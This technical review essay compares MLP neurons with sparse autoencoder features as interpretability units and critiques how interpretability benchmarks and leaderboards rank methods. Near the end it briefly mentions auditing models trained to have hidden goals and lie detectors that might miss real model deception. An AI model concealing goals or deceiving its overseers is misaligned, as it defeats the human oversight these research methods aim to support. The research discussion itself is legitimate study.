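Testing whether a feature controls what its label describes calls for a different standard. Prompting is not a relevant baseline here because it reveals nothing about the model's internals, and researchers can study only well-matched features if they report how many they discarded. The relevant comparison is with other directions in the same activations. Difference in means and ReFT-r1 are the obvious candidates, but neither reply reran them on its own selection of concepts.

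## Neurons against learned features again, 2026

AxBench compared SAEs mostly with methods that need labeled examples or extra training. A model's own neurons need neither, but by 2025 few researchers still treated them as a serious rival to SAEs. One reason was that features had usually beaten neurons on the explanation scores of 2023. Another was a finding by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, that a circuit of SAE features could reproduce a model's behavior with far fewer parts than a circuit of neurons. That result depended heavily on which numbers inside the network counted as neurons.

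### Before and after the down projection

Each layer of a language model contains an MLP block, which in most current models works like this:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x, \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

Here $x$ is what the block reads from the residual stream at one token. Two matrices each map $x$ to a longer list. The block applies SiLU, a smooth version of ReLU, to each entry of the first list, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry ($\odot$). The result $h$ holds the hidden activations, 14,336 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. The down projection $W_{\text{down}}$ maps $h$ to the output $m$, a list of 4,096 numbers that the block adds back to the residual stream.

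A neuron is usually one entry of $h$. But earlier circuit studies compared SAE features with the entries of $m$ instead, according to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford and the research lab Transluce.

The entries of $h$ form what researchers call a privileged basis. SiLU and the multiplication act on each entry separately, so mixing the entries before that step would change what the network computes. The entries of $m$ are not privileged in this way. Later layers read the residual stream through matrices, so in principle one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. This would change every entry of $m$ but leave the predictions exactly the same.

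The choice of units greatly affects the count. Hidden neuron $i$ adds $h_i w_i$ to the output, where $w_i$ is its column of $W_{\text{down}}$. If the units are hidden activations, a circuit needs only one to keep that contribution. If the units are output coordinates, the contribution is spread over up to 4,096 of them, and a circuit with only a few dozen keeps a small part of it, mixed with small parts of the contributions from every other neuron in the layer.

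### A hundredfold drop in circuit size

Arora and colleagues tested this on Marks and colleagues' own benchmark, which has four tasks on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in number.

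They used 300 pairs per task to choose a circuit and 40 others to test it. Integrated gradients gave every unit a score for its effect on the model's preference for the right verb, and the $k$ highest-scoring units became the circuit. (The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units.) To test the circuit, they set the remaining units to their averages over the dataset and computed faithfulness as Mueller and colleagues do, subtracting the emptied model's preference. They also computed

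$$\text{completeness} = \frac{p_{\bar C} - p_{\varnothing}}{p_{M} - p_{\varnothing}}$$

Here $p_M$ is the full model's preference, $p_\varnothing$ is the preference with every unit averaged, and $p_{\bar C}$ is the preference with only the circuit's units averaged. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the preference is 4 for the full model, 0 with every unit averaged, 3.6 for the circuit alone, and 1.2 for the model without the circuit. Faithfulness is then 0.9, close to the ideal of 1, but completeness is 0.3, which means that units outside the circuit can produce part of the preference without it.

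Circuits were about 100 times smaller with hidden activations as the units than with output coordinates. Rescaling can't explain this difference, because both choices of unit have the same upper and lower limits. The down projection is linear, so averaging every entry of $h$ produces the same output as averaging every entry of $m$, and $p_\varnothing$ is identical. The same holds for an SAE trained on $m$, provided the test also averages the SAE's reconstruction error. Circuits in the attention outputs or the residual stream have different lower limits, since emptying them removes different parts of the model, so comparisons with them are less direct.

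So few neurons may suffice because integrated gradients gave hidden activations more extreme scores than the other units, leaving the highest-scoring activations with a larger share of the total. Their highest scores were also spread fairly evenly across the model's layers, while those of the output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

### One gradient instead of ten

After the change of units, circuits of SAE features found with integrated gradients were still somewhat smaller than circuits of hidden neurons. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing the method used to choose the units.

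For a unit inside a model, integrated gradients averages the gradient while the unit's activation moves from its value in the partner sentence to its value in the original. That took ten backward passes in these experiments, and the result can be noisy in deep models. The replacement, RelP, needs one pass:

$$\mathrm{RelP}_v = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial\, p(M_{\text{replacement}})}{\partial v}$$

$\Delta v$ is the difference between the unit's two activations. The gradient comes from a simplified version of the model that freezes the residual stream's normalizing divisor, SiLU's multiplier, and the attention weights at their current values. The remaining computation is linear except for the multiplication inside each MLP block.

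That multiplication needs its own correction. Suppose the two factors of a hidden activation are 3 and 2, so their product is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient credits 3 × 2 = 6 to the first and 2 × 3 = 6 to the second, for a total of 12, which is twice the product. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product. Without this rule, a unit whose influence passed through three later MLP blocks would get eight times the credit it should, while a unit acting directly on the output would get the right amount. The halving is also a normalization, and omitting it could change which units the circuit includes.

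RelP was used only to choose the units, and all the tests still ran on the original model. With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. SAEs trained on MLP outputs improved only slightly, and SAEs on the residual stream did not improve. RelP therefore erased the SAEs' lead but did not put neurons ahead.

The comparison used the same sentences, the same replacement values and both search methods for SAEs and neurons, so it was about as even as any comparison of the two. But it favored SAEs in how it treated reconstruction error. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and Arora and colleagues followed Marks and colleagues in letting a circuit include the leftover error as a unit if it scored highly enough. Such a unit holds thousands of numbers that no feature explains, yet adds only 1 to the size of the circuit. Neurons leave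 no such error, so their circuits have no equivalent unit. Banning these units, or counting them by how much information they hold, would make the comparison harder on SAEs.

Counting units also gives a neuron and a feature equal weight. The public SAEs in this test had dictionaries of 32,768 features, eight times the length of the model's activation vectors, so naming one feature takes 15 bits, compared with about 13.8 for one hidden neuron. Description length would therefore slightly favor the neurons, before counting the bits for the activations.

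RelP may be less of an advance than the tie suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls it the best attribution method on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, which tests how well methods find circuits among much larger parts, such as attention heads. But the published distances for Llama 3.1 (lower is better) average 0.084 over the five tasks for RelP and 0.080 for plain EAP, an older method that also needs little computation. Integrated gradients over inputs averages 0.096. The choice of method hardly matters for parts that large, so RelP seems useful mostly for ranking small units.

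### Without matched sentences

For most behaviors, nobody can write a partner sentence that differs in the right way. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the search with only the original sentences, using zero as the reference value for each unit's score. Circuits made of hidden neurons were now considerably smaller than those made of the alternatives, even with integrated gradients, and RelP made them smaller still. The result also held when they removed units by setting them to zero instead of to the average.

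This hints at a reversal, because SAE features had been ahead with matched sentences and integrated gradients. A zero reference gives a unit credit for its whole activation, including any part that is the same in singular and plural sentences. A unit whose activation hardly varies can then be included in the circuit, even though it contributes almost nothing in a test that replaces excluded units with their averages. It isn't obvious why this should hurt SAE features more than neurons, and the paper doesn't give a separate margin over SAEs, so the evidence for a tie is stronger than the evidence for any lead by the neurons.

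The tie is also better established for Llama than for other models. On Gemma-2-2B, hidden activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than output coordinates did, but the paper says only that these activations approached or remained competitive with the SAEs. The same is true for Gemma-2-9B. Quadrupling the SAE dictionary from about 16,000 to 65,000 features made little difference.

### Small circuits that are still hard to read

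Researchers can find 200 neurons without understanding what they do. In a circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the automated description of the top-scoring neuron at the subject noun mentions the Portuguese word "podem" for positive activations and "direct references to objects or concepts" for negative ones. Arora and colleagues read the text that activated the neuron most strongly and concluded that its negative activations respond to plural subjects in English, which is what the task needs. A judge relying on the automated description would probably have given this neuron a poor score.

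The results are worse for connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, it took about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. The test covered only hidden neurons, so it doesn't show whether SAE features would need fewer connections.

In one case study, Llama 3.1 8B was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The search returned 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's top answer. Earlier work had used cross-layer transcoders, which are learned dictionaries that imitate what MLP blocks compute, to find similar groups in another model. The match shows that neurons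 can support the same kind of explanation, but it doesn't show which kind of unit supports it better, because the models differ and the researchers picked the neurons by hand.

Groups of neurons can also look important only because of the reference value used to replace their activations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The group had a similar effect on new questions, so it was a good circuit by the usual standards. But replacing the same 12 activations with their values from questions about other capitals changed the preference by at most 1 percent. The activations barely varied between questions (typically by 0.12, against a magnitude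 of 2.53), so zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal. There was no sign that the neurons held information about any particular capital.

This was not true of every group. In a second experiment, the models had to combine two facts, such as the main character of *The Lion King* and that character's enemy. In a larger Qwen model, Yavuz selected neurons by setting their activations to zero. Replacing those activations with values from another question did about as much damage as zeroing them. Both groups passed the random control, and only the test with values from another question distinguished them. Yavuz did not test SAE features, which may well show the same effect.

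### Goodfire's case for neurons

The claim that neurons are readable after all reached its widest audience in the fall of 2026 through Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October, Nick Cammarata, who had helped start OpenAI's project on explaining neurons, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay arguing that the field had given up on neurons too early. It estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The essay contrasts this with OpenAI's 2023 project, which found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

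Those percentages count different things. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. If every neuron in a model had one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative, all of the poles would have a single function but none of the neurons would. Splitting by sign is reasonable, since the two signs push the output in opposite directions and an SAE feature normally has only one sign. But it raises the count, as does the treatment of weak activations. Cammarata says that the 90 percent depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and is somewhat against standardizing such choices across neurons. Leaving them unstandardized may be sensible when studying a particular neuron, but it makes the figure nearly useless for comparing neurons with SAE features, whose weak activations are also harder to explain than their strong ones.

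In a more exact companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent.

Whether a 2.9 percent rise in loss is small depends on the starting loss. Under the scaling curve used earlier to convert loss into compute, with the same illustrative constants, a model whose loss rises 2.9 percent from 3.0 matches one trained with 65 percent of the compute, but if the loss starts at 2.0, the figure is only 31 percent. But the removal affects every layer at once, whereas SAEs are usually tested by inserting a reconstruction at a single layer. The 2.9 percent therefore comes from a harsher test than most published SAE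 scores, and the two are not directly comparable.

Tigges and colleagues had research agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it. Given the description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. In a more demanding test, simulated activations repaired 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron that such a repair could undo, though only where the neuron fires strongly. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

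These results are much better than neurons got in 2023, but the model is also far larger, the explainers can run experiments instead of reading a few passages, and the study concentrates on strong activations, above roughly the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Random text is also the easiest to distinguish from text that activates a neuron, because it seldom contains near misses. SAE features have scored around 0.9 on tests of this kind, and SAEs with a random decoder have scored nearly as high.

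The study includes random directions as a control in its analysis of what neurons compute. This is the right control for testing whether the neurons' own axes are special, since a random direction mixes many neurons. But it can't show whether neurons are easier or harder to explain than SAE features. That comparison would require the same agents to describe SAE features from the same layers, with the same share of weak activations left out, and the study gives no such score with its headline figures.

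### Shares and numbers

Later in November, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in a reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, that the 92.2 percent figure covers only the experts the router has chosen. The model also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire had left it untouched. Of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the test kept 320, or 7.8 percent. Counting the shared expert, it kept about 18 percent. (The arithmetic works out if the shared expert has 512 neurons, since 832 out of 4,608 is 18 percent.) When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12 percent were enough for the same loss.

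The reply then held the rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep. The answer depends on whether to divide by the number of neurons in the model. These are the smallest and largest models in the Gemma 3 family:

| | Gemma 3, 270 million | Gemma 3, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons kept per token | 37.9% | 21.5% |
| Number of neurons kept per token | 14,000 | 286,000 |

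The larger model is sparser when measured by the share of neurons but about twenty times denser when measured by their number, because it has 36 times as many neurons. The same reversal appears in all four families of ordinary, single-MLP models that the reply tested, although the number rose only 1.4-fold in one family.

Either measure can be right, depending on the question. The share shows how selective a typical neuron is, while the number determines how much a person or program has to read to cover everything the model used on a token. inneratom-ai clearly regards the number as the better measure of cleanliness. That seems right for comparing neurons with SAEs, because researchers have always judged SAEs by L0, which is a number. However, a larger model also does more on each token, so it might need more parts under any description.

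The choice of tokens also matters for mixture-of-experts models. Expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them. But in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens, so sorting the tokens accounted for much of the apparent selectivity in those models. The reply did not include this check for Goodfire's model, where the router depends less on which token it is handling.

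In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used and suggested trying nonsense, system prompts, jailbreaks, strange tokens known to disrupt models, and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. The post reports no results, but this is a serious objection for anyone who wants to use interpretability for safety, because neurons that are easy to explain on ordinary web text may behave differently on the inputs that matter. The objection also applies to SAEs, perhaps more strongly, because their dictionaries are learned from a particular sample of text.

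### Reading neurons by what they write

Most tests of neurons examine which inputs activate them. Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows program, published on November 23, 2026, start instead from what a neuron outputs. A hidden neuron always adds the same vector $w_i$ to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so it can respond to several unrelated inputs and still have a single effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John", which its automated description doesn't mention.

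By this standard, neurons look much cleaner. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron's output vector also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

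The 1 percent is a share of cases, not neurons, and it measures something different from the 2023 scores. A neuron that writes "John" on two unrelated subjects passes this test but would probably fail a test of whether one short description predicts where it fires. The first test is better for learning what a neuron does to the output, while a monitor that raises an alarm when a neuron fires needs the second.

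In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried neurons on practical tasks. They chose neurons using the text that activates them, their automated descriptions and a reading of their output vectors. The selected neurons mostly beat keyword or similarity searches at spotting harmful text, but they usually lost to classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering.

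This result is impressive for units that needed no separate training, but it doesn't show that neurons outperform SAEs, even though SAEs trailed several trained methods in AxBench. Selecting SAE features by their effect on the output also greatly improved their steering, and the neurons here were selected that way from the start. A fair test would have the same agent choose from a dictionary of features and from the model's neurons for the same concepts.

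Neurons have an advantage that no score measures. After finetuning, each neuron keeps the same position and usually a similar role, so researchers can compare the two versions of the model neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap used such comparisons to help an auditor find hidden behaviors in finetuned models. A dictionary trained on the original model may fit the finetuned one badly, and if researchers train a second dictionary, they have to match its features to those in the first.

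### What is left of the old conclusion

Neuron circuits do not have to be 100 times larger than SAE circuits, at least for subject-verb agreement, which removes one part of the case against neurons. The old result came mostly from counting output coordinates, a poor unit for comparing circuit sizes, so there is no reason to treat the two comparisons as equally valid.

The result does not cover coordinates of the residual stream, where many SAEs operate and where Cunningham and colleagues made their comparison in 2023. No elementwise step gives those coordinates a special role, and there are fewer of them than there are hidden neurons in a single layer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained model that is short of capacity should compress concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons,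 because the residual stream needs compression more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, dictionaries remain useful for the residual stream, and the field's mistake was to extend the case for them to MLP blocks. However, this argument is about what networks should do, and it is consistent with the circuit results but does not depend on them.

The claim that people and language models find features easier to explain than neurons has also not been refuted. Bricken and colleagues (2023) used true hidden neurons, so the mistake about output coordinates doesn't affect their result, which strongly favored features. Their model had only one layer, and Cammarata is right that modern models might differ. But in image models, too, Colin and colleagues (2026) found that people understood the directions of learned dictionaries better than single neurons. Cammarata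 argues that design faults in older image models made their late neurons illegible. By Cammarata's own account, ordinary improvements to the architecture of one well-known network, with the same size and training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99 to 100 percent. Such faults could explain a poor result for neurons in an old network. Testing whether a dictionary still adds anything would require repeating the human test on the improved network, comparing its neurons with a dictionary trained on it.

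Sparsity on ordinary text is the hardest part to judge. Gemma 3's largest model needs 286,000 neurons per token across 62 layers, or about 4,600 per layer, and Goodfire's model keeps 320 per layer even without its shared expert. Karvonen and colleagues recommend SAEs with fewer active features, 50 to 150, but these counts are not directly comparable. The neuron counts were measured with every layer cut at once and the loss kept within 2.9 percent, and errors from SAEs would accumulate if they replaced every layer too. A fair comparison would use the total L0 that SAEs need across all layers to stay within the same 2.9 percent.

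## What leaderboards can and cannot rank: evidence and proposals of 2026

The published scores for neurons and SAEs come from different texts, judges and samples of features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zürich measured how much such settings affect scores. They concluded that differences in autointerpretability scores between papers may reflect how the features were scored rather than which SAE is better. Their data support part of this conclusion.

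They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. In each test, a language model explained about 250 active features, and Gemini Flash, a Google model, scored the explanations in four ways. Three of these were simulation, detection and fuzzing. The fourth, purity, measures whether the passages that activate a feature most strongly also express the concept in its explanation. The researchers changed one setting at a time:

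- the text collection (mixed web text, cleaned web text, Wikipedia or code)
- the sample of ten passages, drawn five times from each feature's 100 strongest
- the model that wrote the explanation (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)
- the SAE design (BatchTopK, Matryoshka or the standard ReLU design)

For the first four settings, they measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

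$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a feature's score across settings. If the standard deviation is 0.2 between features and 0.1 within each feature, the ICC is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. Values below 0.5 count as poor. The table gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| Setting varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
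|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Sample of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation mattered little except in fuzzing, but drawing a new sample of passages mattered a great deal. One Pythia feature got almost the same explanation, a description of algebraic equations, from all five samples. Its simulation scores still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Low values across text collections are less worrying, because a feature may really be easier to describe in code than in encyclopedia articles.

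The ICC can also be low merely because all the scores move together from sample to sample. Suppose one feature scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on three samples and another scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The second feature always scores higher, but the ICC is −0.14. Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the ten best features from each sample, which avoids this problem. For simulation on Pythia, two such lists had on average about a third of a feature in common, slightly less than two random lists would. The study's most solid result is that a researcher who picks ten well-explained features from one run will probably get a different ten from the next.

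The main result is that the scoring settings together account for more variance than the SAE design does. According to the main text, the sample of passages accounts for 59 percent of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia and the design for less than 7 percent, and the design's share never exceeds 11 percent for any score or model. The appendix instead gives 50 percent, 2 percent and a maximum of 15 percent for these figures. The design's share is small either way, but it depends on which alternatives the researchers included. The shares add up to about 100 percent without counting differences between features, so each is a share of the variance that the chosen settings produced. Adding an SAE with random weights as a fourth design would probably have raised the design's share without changing any existing score.

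### Single features and averages

A comparison of designs averages scores over many features, and the average can be reliable even when the individual scores are not. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and independent errors, the average over 250 features has a standard error of 0.3/√250 ≈ 0.02.

The same point applies to the gaps between designs. The largest gap on Pythia, between Matryoshka and the standard design on simulation, was 0.44 standard deviations, which the paper calls small to medium. That figure describes how much the two designs' feature scores overlap. With about 250 features per design, the gap is also about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to come from the choice of features alone.

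The published averages show how far the sample of passages can move them. This table gives the highest average minus the lowest:

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five samples, Pythia | 0.646 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.321 |
| Five samples, Apertus | 0.587 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.327 |
| Three designs, Pythia | 0.154 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| Three designs, Apertus | 0.167 | 0.082 | 0.004 | 0.069 |

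Average detection and fuzzing scores hardly changed between samples, even though the ranking of individual features did. Average simulation and purity scores varied much more between samples than between designs.

Independent sampling errors can't explain swings of that size. The pattern is also nearly the same on both models. The five simulation averages were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Two models with different features should not score high and low on the same random samples by chance. The likely cause is something shared by all features in a sample, such as a random seed that picked passages from the same positions in every feature's list. If so, much of the largest share in the variance breakdown is an artifact of the set-up, and would shrink if each feature had its own seed.

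The risk of comparing results across papers depends on the score. A simulation average from another paper could contain a shift larger than any difference between designs, whatever its cause. For detection, changing the text collection moved the Pythia average by 0.033, compared with 0.021 between the best and worst designs, so comparing papers that used different text is also risky. When one paper tests every design on the same text and sample, such shifts cancel unless they affect some designs more than others. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the designs under only one combination of text and sample, so they did not test whether a different combination would change the order of the designs.

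One proposed stability check is to repeat the scoring on several samples and distrust a score if its ICC is below 0.5, or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as random lists. This test is good for choosing features to study but wrong for ranking designs. Detection fails it on Pythia with an ICC of 0.18, although its average changed by only 0.018. Scoring every design on each sample and counting how often the same one wins would test the ranking directly.

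They also want papers to report the text collection, how passages were selected, the number of samples, the explaining model and one measure of stability. The list leaves out the judge, the L0 and the share of features that never fired, any of which can change a comparison.

### Averaging over tasks

Leaderboards usually combine several tasks into one number, which can reverse a ranking even if every task score is exact. Take two methods and two tasks:

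| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Method B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| B divided by A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| A divided by B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

A paper that uses method A as its baseline can report that method B is 25 percent better on average, and a paper that uses B as its baseline can report the same advantage for A.

People who compared the speeds of computers met this problem decades ago. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for normalized results. It multiplies the $n$ results and takes the $n$th root. For scores $a_i$ and $b_i$,

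$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{a_i}{b_i}\right)^{1/n} = \frac{\left(\prod a_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod b_i\right)^{1/n}}$$

The geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so the order no longer depends on which method is the divisor. In the example, both methods have a geometric mean of 0.4, so they tie.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that this measure is consistent but "consistently wrong", using an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper. The table gives running times, so lower is better, and the first program makes up 60 percent of the work.

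| | Computer X | Computer Y | Computer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted average | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Y is the slowest computer for this mix of work, but it has the best geometric mean. Smith's rule is to add up the times first and normalize afterwards, if at all. (Fleming and Wallace also accepted adding raw times when the total means something.)

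Smith's rule works because seconds from different programs add up to the time a user waits. Interpretability scores seldom have such a total. The sum of a correlation on one task and a success rate on another has no meaning, so someone has to decide how to weight them. The geometric mean implicitly sets those weights by treating a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 as equal to one from 0.4 to 0.8. A single zero also makes the whole score zero, and negative scores, which occur in simulation and circuit faithfulness, have no usable geometric mean.

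The geometric mean is also sensitive to the floor. If method A scores 0.2 and 0.9 instead, its geometric mean is 0.42, which beats B's 0.40. After subtracting a chance level of 0.1 from every score, A has 0.28 and B has 0.30, so B leads. With the ordinary average, subtracting the same floor from every score can't change the order of the methods, but dividing each task's scores by a different number can. So the geometric mean is safer when the scale of each task is arbitrary and zero is meaningful, and the ordinary average is safer when the scales are comparable and the floor is in doubt.

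Average ranks avoid both problems, but adding a third method can reverse the order of the other two. Suppose A beats B on three of five tasks. A's ranks add up to 7 and B's to 8, so A leads. If a third method comes last on those three tasks and falls between B and A on the other two, A's total rises to 9 while B's stays at 8. B now leads, even though neither method's scores have changed.

### Rankings that depend on the data

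The same thing happens on language model leaderboards, where more researchers have studied it. LMArena ranks chatbots by people's votes on their answers. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that its rankings vary substantially between kinds of prompt, with sharp differences in mathematics and data processing, and proposes an interface that lets users choose which kinds to emphasize. An interpretability leaderboard could let readers apply their own weights by publishing the score of every feature or task, though readers could also search for weights that favor a method they like.

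In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers audited their own ranking of eight language models. They repeatedly drew new sets of prompts at random from the originals and scored all the models on each set, so a hard set lowered all the scores together. The four models in the middle kept their exact rank in only 27 to 48 percent of the draws. Guessing one of eight ranks would succeed only 12.5 percent of the time, so the middle of the ranking still has some information, although the paper compares it to a coin flip. A more troubling problem is that the researchers had not recorded their rule for choosing which results to use when a prompt had been tested in more than one round. An equally reasonable rule changed the results of four of the eight models.

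Researchers in biology compare methods by how well they recover known links between genes, then cite the ranking as evidence that one model has learned more real biology. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) points out that papers rarely report or control which candidate links they scored, which reference network they used or which tissue the data came from. If the ranking depends on those choices, a laboratory that relies on it might spend its time testing the wrong genes.

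One proposal would penalize unstable results directly. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) wants leaderboards for explanations to report how much a model's stability score $S_{M,a}$ varies across attribution methods $a$:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{method}}(M) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\left(S_{M,a} - \bar{S}_M\right)^2$$

Reporting how much a model's scores vary across methods is useful, but penalizing that variance could rank worse models above better ones. A model that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with three methods has a variance of 0.0067, while one that scores 0.5 with all three has a variance of zero, although the first scores higher every time. Some methods may also give higher scores to every model. Subtracting each method's average over all models before computing the variance would leave only the variation that can affect the ranking.

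### Whether the field should have leaderboards at all

Christopher Potts, who helped create AxBench, defends benchmarks because they help outsiders get attention, which may be a reason to keep ranking interpretability methods despite these problems. If an unusual idea scores well, people will look at it, whoever proposed it. Without benchmarks, he argues, a field follows fashion, and well-known groups get attention regardless of their results. He also worries that benchmarks encourage people to refine old ideas instead of trying new ones, but notes that a small team built AxBench in a few months with little money, so large laboratories could easily build more.

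Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) that interpretability lacks a mature field's shared understanding of what its standard measurements mean. Researchers still disagree about basic concepts such as features, so a paper can measure something carefully even though nobody knows whether it tracks the property of interest. In Olah and Jermyn's own work on dictionary learning, a change to the training penalty looked promising in summary statistics until they inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

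Instead, they recommend looking for patterns so detailed that neither chance nor the measuring instrument could have produced them, as Robert Hooke did when he saw cells through a microscope. They concede that qualitative work can easily fool people too, and give the example of saliency maps, whose striking structure may come mostly from the image, as the tests on random networks had shown.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) for measuring progress on practical tasks. The team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs on the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity, and now thinks it would have learned faster from other tests. Nobody knew what they could do with a somewhat lower reconstruction error. The team says a practical task should be one where success would convince researchers that they were closer to their real goal. In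 one such task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and a second group, not told the goal, tries to find it. The team also recommends first trying simple methods such as prompting.

The post acknowledges that practical tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes that it should lie could score perfectly on a test and still miss real deception. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that the approach sits between two goals, understanding the machine and improving the metric, and that researchers should commit to one. Commenters on the original post argue that important discoveries often come from curiosity. The team accepts that some researchers should work that way but thinks too many already do.

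These positions address different stages of research, so they conflict less than they seem to. Inspecting features can show that a score measures the wrong thing, which no leaderboard built on that score can reveal. A practical task gives a reason to care about the score. Once two methods are meant to do the same task, someone has to compare them, and Potts is right that a public test is fairer than relying on reputation. But practical tasks don't remove the choices that reverse rankings. In steering, for example, how SAEs ranked still depended on which features and concepts researchers counted.

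### Running every reasonable analysis

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run the same test on every reasonable combination of data-processing choices and report all the results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed this for psychology in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They point out that raw data don't determine a single data set, because researchers have to decide what to exclude, how to group answers and how to transform numbers. Short and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide for many disciplines, still describe such decisions as often defensible but rarely based on strong theory.

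A multiverse analysis can show how fragile a result is. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalyzed a study of code review in 3,072 ways, and only six of these analyses (0.2 percent) matched the original on all four outcomes. This standard is strict, since an analysis fails it with a single mismatch. Opposite results were rare for two of the outcomes, so some of the original findings held up much better than the 0.2 percent suggests.

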